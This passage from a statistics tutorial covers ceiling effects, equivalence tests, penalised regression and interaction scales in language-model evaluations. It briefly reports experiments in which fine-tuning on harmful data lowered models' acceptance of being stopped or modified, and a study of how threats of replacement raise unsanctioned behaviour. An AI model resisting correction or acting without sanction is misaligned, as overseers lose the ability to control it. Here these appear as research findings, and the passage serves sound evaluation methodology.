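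Answers to new medical questions have the same problem at the other end of the scale. At 75%, the model gave harmful advice on 42% of these questions without reasoning and on 2% with it. But the baseline version gave no harmful advice in either setting, so the sizes of the two shifts in log-odds are unknown. Both baseline rates could be below 1% and still differ by several log-odds units.

The test on being stopped or modified is more useful here because its baseline with reasoning was only 88.5%. Without reasoning, acceptance fell by 10.1 points at 75%. Whatever the baseline, a fall of that size is a shift of at least 0.41 log-odds units, which would lower acceptance from 88.5% by at least 4.8 points. The observed change with reasoning was +0.3 points, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +3.6. This suggests that a ceiling alone does not explain the lack of difference, though Kaplan warns that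 these results depend on how the scorer treats replies that take no position.

### A dispute about a ceiling in psychology

Psychologists have argued over a similar question. In 2008, Schnall, Benton and Harvey reported that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after washing their hands or reading words related to cleanliness. In *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014) repeated both experiments with samples that had over 99% power to detect the original effects, and found no evidence of either effect.

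Schnall (2014), in *Clean Data*, attributed the failure to replicate to a ceiling. About 41% of ratings in the replications were the harshest possible, compared with 23% in the original experiments. The harshest rating was also the most common one on 10 of the 12 replication items. The predicted effect would have lowered the ratings, and the scale had room for them to fall. But if people's true judgments were well beyond the top of the scale, they could become milder without changing the rating.

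In a rejoinder printed with Schnall's commentary, Johnson and colleagues pointed out that women gave harsher ratings than men in both replications, with a Cohen's d of 0.41 and 0.69. The original effects of cleanliness were 0.61 and 0.85. The difference between men and women was therefore a fairly demanding positive control, because it was smaller than the effect they were looking for. They also removed all ratings at the top of the scale and still found no effect of cleanliness.

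Simonsohn (2014), in *Ceiling Effects and Replications*, thought both sides had analysed the ceiling badly. Schnall had divided the effect on each item by the sum of the two average ratings, which makes the same difference look smaller on higher-rated items even without a ceiling. Removing the top ratings can substantially reduce power, for example from 50% to 20% in Simonsohn's simulations, so a null result after removing them is weak evidence.

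Simonsohn instead compared the full distributions of ratings, because a ceiling can hide a difference at the top of the scale but should leave it visible lower down. In the original hand-washing experiment, the effect was largest for ratings between 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale. About 60% of the replication's ratings fell in that range, yet the two conditions did not differ there. A Tobit analysis also gave effects less than a twentieth of the original size. Schnall replied that a Tobit model depends on its assumptions and that a null result with so many extreme ratings remains inconclusive.

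The ceiling probably made the replications less sensitive. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) cites another researcher's simulation in which power to detect the original effect was between 70% and 84% with the ceiling present. The paper's own analysis suggests that an effect of the original size would very probably have remained detectable. Johnson and colleagues also ran a larger online replication with 736 students and estimated d at −0.05 (interval −0.19 to +0.10). The ceiling is therefore unlikely to explain the failed replication.

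Simonsohn's comparison works because most of the ratings were below the top of the scale. If a model refuses 99% of requests, only the remaining 1% can show a difference. With two categories, there is no range of lower ratings to compare, so the experimenter needs items with lower baseline rates or a condition such as Kaplan's, with reasoning turned off.

### Equivalence bounds

An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one against a fall as large as the limit and one against a rise as large. If both are significant at the 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the limit in both directions.

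Kaplan reports the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the self-interest test at 75% with reasoning on, that interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the equivalence bound is 2.9 points. For the second training run, the bound is 4.3 points. Both bounds are within Kaplan's 5-point reference limit, but Kaplan computed them after the experiments and had not formally set the limit beforehand.

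Near a ceiling, a limit set in percentage points can be far too wide. A fall of 5 points from 96.6% is 0.96 log-odds units. Even the bound of 2.9 points allows a fall of 0.65 units, which would lower a rate of 50% to 34%. A rate of 96.6% cannot rise by 5 points, so the experimenter learns nothing by ruling out a rise that large.

The limit should therefore depend on what the experimenter wants to claim. If users will only make requests like those in the test, a limit in percentage points makes sense. If the claim is about the model's tendency, a limit in log-odds is better, because it converts to a different number of percentage points at each baseline. In either case, the experimenter needs to calculate the interval with a method that works for unanimous answers. The usual standard error would give the eight unanimous items from the earlier example an interval with no width, so they would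 pass an equivalence test with any limit.

### How common tests behave near a floor or ceiling

Šimkovic and Träuble used simulations to see which tests still detect a real difference near the end of a scale. They drew two groups of 50 values from distributions with a constant difference in an underlying parameter, and moved both groups towards a floor. The results apply equally to ceilings. They used six types of distribution and repeated each simulation 10,000 times.

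The tests generally lost power as the values approached the floor, and some methods gave stronger evidence for the false conclusion that the groups were the same. Near the floor, a Bayesian t-test on the raw values favoured "no difference" for all six distributions. The equivalence test supported the same conclusion for three of them, including ordered logistic regression, which resembles a rating scale. In that case, the interval for the difference shrank around a value close to zero, although the underlying difference had not changed.

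No single alternative worked best everywhere:

- Converting the values to log-odds before a t-test helped with continuous values between 0 and 1, where it detected the difference up to 19 percentage points more often than a rank-based test.
- With beta-binomial counts, the rank-based test was better by up to 25 points. These counts resemble an experiment that runs each item several times and records how often one answer occurs.
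- With ordered logistic regression, the standard, log-odds and rank-based tests performed about equally well.
- A trimmed t-test, which discards the highest and lowest values, generally performed worst.

Šimkovic and Träuble recommend generalised linear models that account for the limits of the scale, together with calibration studies that show how the measure behaves. When they fitted ordered logistic regression to data generated by the same kind of model, its estimate stayed close to the true difference and its interval widened near the ceiling. Experimenters should want this behaviour, but the test was a best case because the model matched the process that generated the data.

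### When one condition has no variation

Ordinary logistic regression fails if all answers under one condition are the same, because a rate of 100% has no finite log-odds. For example, if a model refuses 40 of 40 requests under one prompt and 34 of 40 different requests under another, statistical software may report a large, arbitrary estimate of the prompt's effect with an enormous standard error.

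Firth's method, named after the statistician David Firth, adds a penalty that keeps the estimate finite. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, it maximises

ln L(β) + ½ · ln |I(β)|

where β stands for the coefficients, L is the likelihood and I is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. The penalty grows as the fitted rates approach 0% or 100%, where the information runs out. For yes/no answers under two conditions, with no other variables, the method amounts to the earlier workaround of adding half an answer to each count. In the example, the estimated change in log-odds is

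ln(34.5 / 6.5) − ln(40.5 / 0.5) = 1.67 − 4.39 = −2.73

An interval based on the penalised likelihood runs from about −7.6 to −0.5. The data give good reason to think that refusals fell, and Fisher's exact test supports this (p = 0.026). But the size of the fall is very uncertain, and the lower end of the interval depends heavily on the penalty. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate would run from −5.6 to +0.2 and wrongly suggest that the direction is unclear.

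Weakly informative priors work similarly, by making very large effects unlikely but not impossible in a Bayesian model. The estimate depends on the prior. In the example, adding 0.1 to each count, which corresponds to a weaker prior, gives an estimate of −4.3, while adding 1 gives −2.1. Reporting the result under several reasonable priors shows readers how much of it comes from the data.

These methods can also estimate a difference when the observed rates are identical. If a model refuses 20 of 20 requests under one condition and 100 of 100 under another, Firth's method estimates that the log-odds differ by 1.6 units, only because the second sample is larger. The confidence interval is very wide, so reporting the estimate without it would mislead readers. If the same items appear under both conditions, the statistical model also has to account for the pairing.

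### Tobit models

Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, extend the Tobit model for bunched ratings, described earlier, to paired scores, such as the same items rated under two conditions. With a true score that is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a maximum rating of b, each rating below the maximum contributes

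φ( (y − μ)/σ ) / σ

to the likelihood, and each rating at the maximum contributes

1 − Φ( (b − μ)/σ )

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative probability.

A Tobit model can work very well if its assumptions hold. In *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, Sayers, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020) simulated hip scores before and after surgery on a scale from 0 to 48. In the version resembling a randomised trial, the true effect on the change in score was −3. Ordinary regression estimated −1.36 and a Tobit model −3.04. However, they had generated the scores from a normal distribution and cut them off at the ends, exactly as the model assumes. When the groups already differed before surgery, even a simple Tobit model was biased.

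The assumptions are harder to defend for a language model's ratings. Wang and Li apply the method only where the top rating stands in for a higher true score. If a reply fully deserves a 7, there may be no higher score for the method to recover. There may also be too few ratings below the top to give a reliable estimate. When 97% of ratings are at the maximum, as in Kaplan's baseline, the estimated mean lies 1.88 standard deviations above the top of the scale, but only about five of 180 replies are left to determine the size of the standard deviation. If all ratings are at the maximum, the likelihood keeps rising as μ increases, so the method gives no estimate.

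A Tobit model can't help with yes/no answers either, because none of them lies between the ends of the scale. Like Firth's method, it replaces missing information with an assumption. If the experimenter kept the full replies, scoring them in more detail may recover some differences. Otherwise, the experimenter will need to collect new data.

### How to report a null result

A null result can be informative, saturated, or inconclusive because there were too few items. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, makes a similar distinction. Its *With a Clean Conscience* lists one later replication of the cleanliness study as "uninformative" because the result did not differ significantly from either zero or the original effect.

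An informative null should state which effect it rules out. Kaplan's main result could be reported like this:

With reasoning on, the aligned rate was 96.6% after training on correct advice and 95.4% after training on data that was 75% harmful (difference −1.2 points, 95% interval −3.2 to +1.4, 30 questions). If the shift had been as large as it was without reasoning, we would have expected the rate to fall by about 12 points. On the same questions, the rate did fall by 12.1 points after training on fully harmful data. We conclude that the shift was smaller with reasoning on, but we cannot rule out a shift of up to about 0.7 log-odds units.

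If there was room for a change but too few items to detect it, the report should give the size of the effect that the experiment could have missed:

With reasoning off, training on data that was 25% harmful changed the aligned rate by −4.7 points (90% interval −9.2 to +0.3). The baseline of 87.8% left room for a fall, but with 30 questions we had 80% power only for changes of at least 8 points. The result is compatible with both no effect and a fall large enough to matter, so we draw no conclusion.

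For a saturated result, the report should explain why the model could have changed without affecting the counts. This example is invented:

> The model refused all 40 requests under both prompts. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points. If the true refusal rate had fallen from 99.9% to 98%, a drop of three log-odds units, there would still have been a 43% chance of seeing 40 refusals under each prompt. We therefore cannot tell from these requests whether the prompt changed the model's tendency to refuse, so we do not count them as evidence against an effect.

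## Comparing effects when the groups start at different levels

Researchers often claim that a condition affects one group, such as a model, language or item category, more than another. Statisticians call this difference an interaction. When the groups start at different rates, a ceiling can create an apparent interaction or hide a real one.

Suppose a new prompt raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% in one language and from 90% to 96% in another. The two gains are equal in log-odds, although the first is more than three times as large in percentage points (20 against 6). The odds of a right answer rise from 1.5 to 4 in the first language and from 9 to 24 in the second. Both increase by a factor of 8/3, which is 0.98 log-odds units.

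Equal gains in points can also be unequal in log-odds. If accuracy in the first language rose only from 60% to 66%, both languages would gain 6 points, but the gain in log-odds would be 0.26 in the first language and 0.98 in the second.

Another reasonable scale is the share of errors removed. In the original example, the prompt removes 50% of the errors in the first language (from 40% to 20%) and 60% in the second (from 10% to 4%), so the second language benefits more by this measure. The probit scale is also reasonable. It resembles log-odds but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve. The table shows where the second language would have to end up for the prompt to have "the same effect" in both.

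| Scale | Effect in the first language | Equal effect from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +20 points | 110%, impossible |
| Ratio of error rates | Halved | 95% |
| Log-odds | +0.98 | 96% |
| Probit | +0.59 | 96.9% |

The scales can give different answers even far from a ceiling. Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, starts from a success rate of 60%, which one treatment raises to 80% and another lowers to 30%. If the treatments don't interact, applying both gives 50% when effects add in percentage points, 40% when they multiply the rate, and 53.3% when they add in log-odds. So with enough data, a result that shows no interaction on one scale will show one on another.

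### Which interactions depend on the scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a larger drop in recall does not necessarily mean faster forgetting. In a hypothetical experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, and recall falls more in one condition than in the other. Forgetting is a loss of stored information, and nobody knows exactly how the quality of that information translates into a rate of recall. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship, all consistent with the same data. Under two of them, people also lost more information in the condition where recall fell more. Under the third, they lost the same amount in both conditions, and under the fourth, they lost more in the other condition.

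Crossover interactions don't have this problem. If a prompt raises accuracy in one language and lowers it in another, every scale that keeps rates in the same order will show one rise and one fall.

An interaction is also a crossover if both languages improve but the one that started lower ends higher. Suppose one rises from 60% to 80% and the other from 70% to 75%. The second rise falls within the first, so the first is larger on any scale that keeps scores in the same order. Rises from 60% to 80% and from 90% to 96% don't overlap, so a scale that stretches the top far enough can make the second one larger.

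Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, like the logistic curve, doesn't help unless we also know its exact form. Without the exact form, according to Loftus, we can interpret only crossovers, because an S-shaped curve gets steeper in one part and flatter in another.

Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the argument to all three effects in a comparison of two groups under two conditions, and conclude that the smallest is always uninterpretable. In the original example, the prompt's average effect is 13 points, the average difference between the languages is 23, and the interaction (half the difference between the two gains) is 7. The interaction is the smallest, so a change of scale can remove it. If one language instead goes from 60% to 80% and the other from 70% to 75%, the prompt's average effect is 12.5 points, the average difference between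 the languages is 2.5, and the interaction is 7.5. The interaction now holds on any scale, but a change of scale can change which language is better on average.

### Replies to Loftus

More than three decades later, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) found in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that psychologists mostly overlooked the problem. They examined 66 significant interactions from one year of a journal on ageing and classified only four as clear crossovers. When they showed 100 students and researchers a graph of an interaction that a change of scale could remove, only four recognised that it was removable.

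Many of the 66 were borderline cases, in which a condition affects one group but not the other. Loftus counted these as interpretable, since a zero effect is zero on every scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues object that a non-significant result doesn't establish a zero effect, especially at a ceiling, where tests have very little power. If one model refuses every request under both prompts and another refuses fewer under the second, the first model's tendency to refuse may also have changed without changing its refusal rate, even though the pattern may look like an interaction that no change of scale could remove.

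They also considered the suggestion that researchers convert rates to log-odds before looking for interactions, and replied that a scale can suit the statistics without matching the underlying process. They thought there may be no single proper scale, because a process can be described at several levels, each with its own scale. A reviewer had pointed out that knowing older people forget more over a week is useful, whatever the process behind it. They agreed, and said their objection applies only when researchers extend a finding about observed rates to the process that produced them.

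### Choosing a scale to fit the claim

The scale should therefore depend on the claim, as with equivalence bounds. Percentage points are better when the practical consequence matters. For every 1,000 questions in each language, the prompt in the original example yields 200 more right answers in the first language and 60 more in the second. A developer who can deploy it in only one language should choose the first, even though the log-odds gains are equal.

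Log-odds are usually more suitable for claims about a model's tendency. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used them in *Propensity Inference* to study how 12 features of a scenario, such as a threat to replace the model, affect unsanctioned behaviour. They tested 23 models in 11 scenarios and gave each combination of model and scenario its own baseline when they pooled the data. They regard rises from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% as about equal, because each roughly doubles the odds. In every 1,000 runs, however, these rises would mean about 10, 50, 170 and 20 more cases, and that difference matters to anyone dealing with the consequences.

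Järviniemi and colleagues argue that log-odds are more principled, but their argument doesn't show that a given feature shifts the log-odds equally at every baseline. An equal shift is most plausible when a model answers with a single label and the temperature is the same for both groups. For models that reason before answering, whether the shift is equal is an empirical question.

*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on social networks, distinguishes two kinds of interaction. A "mechanical" interaction appears in the probabilities only because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends, while a "conceptual" one is also present in the underlying preferences. If log-odds are the right scale, the contrast between 20 and 6 points is purely mechanical. Neither log-odds nor probabilities are the right scale by default, and Grossmann notes that much of the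 advice on interactions assumes that probabilities matter.

### Do larger models narrow the gap between languages?

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, from October 2026, shows how hard it can be to separate the two. The researchers prepared 100 templates for school maths problems in 15 languages and generated 20 problems from each. They tested 46 set-ups of open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, running some models both with and without reasoning.

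Models did better in languages with more text on the web, but this advantage was smaller for larger models. According to the fitted logistic model, about seven times as many web pages in a language raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.77 for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 0.51 for one with 25 billion. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −0.265.

Larger models may really be better at transferring skills to languages with less text. But a strong model has little room to improve in English and much more in Marathi, so a ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after removing either saturated combinations of set-up and language or whole set-ups.

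| Data included | Set-ups | Combinations above 90% | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 171 of 690 | −0.265 |
| Only combinations at or below 90% | 45 | 0 | −0.245 |
| Only set-ups below 95% in English | 29 | 12 | −0.205 |
| Only set-ups below 90% in English | 20 | 0 | −0.188 |

The researchers attribute a quarter to a third of the interaction to the ceiling and consider the rest genuine. They rely on excluding whole set-ups, because dropping individual combinations by their own scores introduces a bias. Suppose a strong model's true accuracy is 91% in a language with a lot of text and 85% in one with little, and each measured score has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the researchers drop scores above 90%, the first language stays in the data only when its score happens to be low. The remaining scores for that language average about 88.5%, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to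 less than 4. Weak models lose no scores, so their gaps stay the same. The filter would therefore make the gap look smaller in strong models, which is the effect under investigation. Excluding a set-up by its English score removes all 15 of its languages together and mostly avoids this bias.

Limiting the comparison to set-ups below 90% in English leaves some selection bias, because English is one of the languages being compared. Only two of these 20 set-ups have more than 13 billion parameters, and both were trained on an unusually large share of non-English text. One of them, Apertus-70B, scored 23% in English and averaged 59% in the other languages. The small gaps among large models in this subset may therefore come from the training data rather than from size. The remaining interaction is statistically significant (p = 0.000014), but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

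Comparing models within one family avoids part of the problem, because they share an architecture and training data. The table uses the published scores of the Qwen2.5 models.

| Parameters | English | Average of the other 14 languages | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 38.6% | 3.0% | 35.7 | 3.01 |
| 1.5 billion | 56.0% | 17.0% | 39.0 | 1.83 |
| 3 billion | 81.5% | 50.7% | 30.8 | 1.45 |
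| 7 billion | 92.1% | 72.3% | 19.8 | 1.50 |
| 14 billion | 95.0% | 83.8% | 11.1 | 1.30 |
| 32 billion | 97.4% | 88.5% | 8.9 | 1.58 |
| 72 billion | 97.5% | 90.7% | 6.8 | 1.39 |

From 3 to 72 billion parameters, the gap falls from 31 points to 7 but barely changes in log-odds. Nearly all of the narrowing in log-odds happens among the smallest models, which are far from the ceiling in English. The last few values are imprecise, because a fall of one point from 97.5% lowers the log-odds by 0.35. Gemma 3 shows a similar pattern, with log-odds gaps of 1.81 at 1 billion parameters, 1.00 at 4 billion and 1.04 at 27 billion. In Qwen3.5 without reasoning, the gap continues to narrow, from 1.50 at 4 billion to 1.18 at 27 billion. Size seems to narrow the gap among small models, but the evidence for large ones is mixed.

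### Why log-odds did not remove the ceiling

The original analysis used log-odds, which would have been enough if accuracy followed a logistic curve up to 100%, but scores may level off earlier. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* counts a reply without a readable answer as wrong, and any remaining faults in the problems would also lower scores. With reasoning, Qwen3.5 scored 97.5%, 98.0% and 98.0% in English at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and 66%, 74% and 90% in Marathi. The English scores suggest a limit near 98%, although three scores are not enough to establish one.

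A limit like this distorts log-odds too. Suppose 2% of right answers are always marked wrong, and a condition raises the true log-odds by one unit. The measured log-odds then rise by 0.95 if the true rate starts at 60%, by 0.61 if it starts at 95%, and by 0.24 if it starts at 99%. English would appear to gain less than Marathi even if the true log-odds rose equally for both.

The curve may also have a different shape. If equal effects were equal shifts on the probit scale, a rise from 60% to 80% would match a rise from 90% to 96.9%. In log-odds, these rises are 0.98 and 1.25, so the group nearer the ceiling would seem to gain more. Assuming the wrong curve can therefore bias the comparison in either direction.

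The researchers checked whether a template's difficulty varies by language. Allowing for this variation made the statistical model fit much better, but every significant effect remained significant and kept its direction.

### When one effect is significant and the other is not

A common mistake is to test the condition's effect in each group separately, find a significant effect in only one, and conclude that the effects differ. The saturated eight-item category could lead a reader to the same false conclusion. Suppose we test the prompt from the original example on 100 separate items per condition in each language.

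| | Points | p | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language, 60% to 80% | +20 | 0.002 | +0.98 |
| Second language, 90% to 96% | +6 | 0.09 | +0.98 |
| Difference between the effects (95% interval) | 14 (−0.2 to 28.2) | 0.054 | 0 (−1.35 to +1.35) |

The effect is significant only in the first language, but the difference between the effects is not significant on either scale when tested directly. The estimated difference in log-odds is exactly zero, but its interval is too wide to show that the effects are equal.

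Directly testing whether two groups' effects differ takes much more data than testing one effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) uses the example of a sample split into two equal groups. Each group's effect has a standard error √2 times that of the overall effect, because each group has half the data. Subtracting one effect from the other to get the interaction multiplies the standard error by √2 again, making it twice that of the overall effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times.

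The blog Data Colada similarly warns that if a study has 80% power to detect an effect, a follow-up with the same number of participants per cell has only 51% power to show that the effect disappears in a second group.

Comparing effects takes even more items near a ceiling. About 80 items per condition are enough to detect a rise from 60% to 80% in one language. If the prompt has no effect in the second language, showing that the two effects differ in log-odds takes about 270 items per condition in each language when the second language starts at 90%, and about 1,700 when it starts at 99%.

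### A procedure for comparing groups

1. Match the baselines where possible. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe memory experiments in which each person studies a list for as long as they need to recall half of it, so that everyone starts at the same level. With language models, the experimenter can select items on which both groups have similar baseline rates and then collect fresh answers. If both groups start at 60%, the one that rises further has the larger effect on every scale that preserves order. Matching the averages alone isn't enough, because a group whose items are nearly all close to 0% or 100% barely moves even if its average is 60%.

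2. Report each group's effect in both percentage points and log-odds, with a direct test of the difference on each scale. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for data between 0 and 1, and at least one other scale when the right one is uncertain. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* calls an interaction scale-independent only if it is significant on every scale considered. This is a strict standard, but it depends on the sample size and on which scales the researchers try.

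3. Repeat the analysis without the saturated groups. It is best to identify them from pilot data or a separate set of items. The report should say how many groups are left and whether they differ from the excluded ones in other ways, as the large models did in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*.

4. State which conclusion survives. For the Qwen2.5 models, this could read:

> The gap between English and the other languages fell from 36 to 7 percentage points as model size increased from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In log-odds, it halved between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters and showed no clear trend after that. We conclude that the gap narrows among small models. Among larger models, it narrows in percentage points, but we cannot tell whether this reflects anything beyond the ceiling in English.
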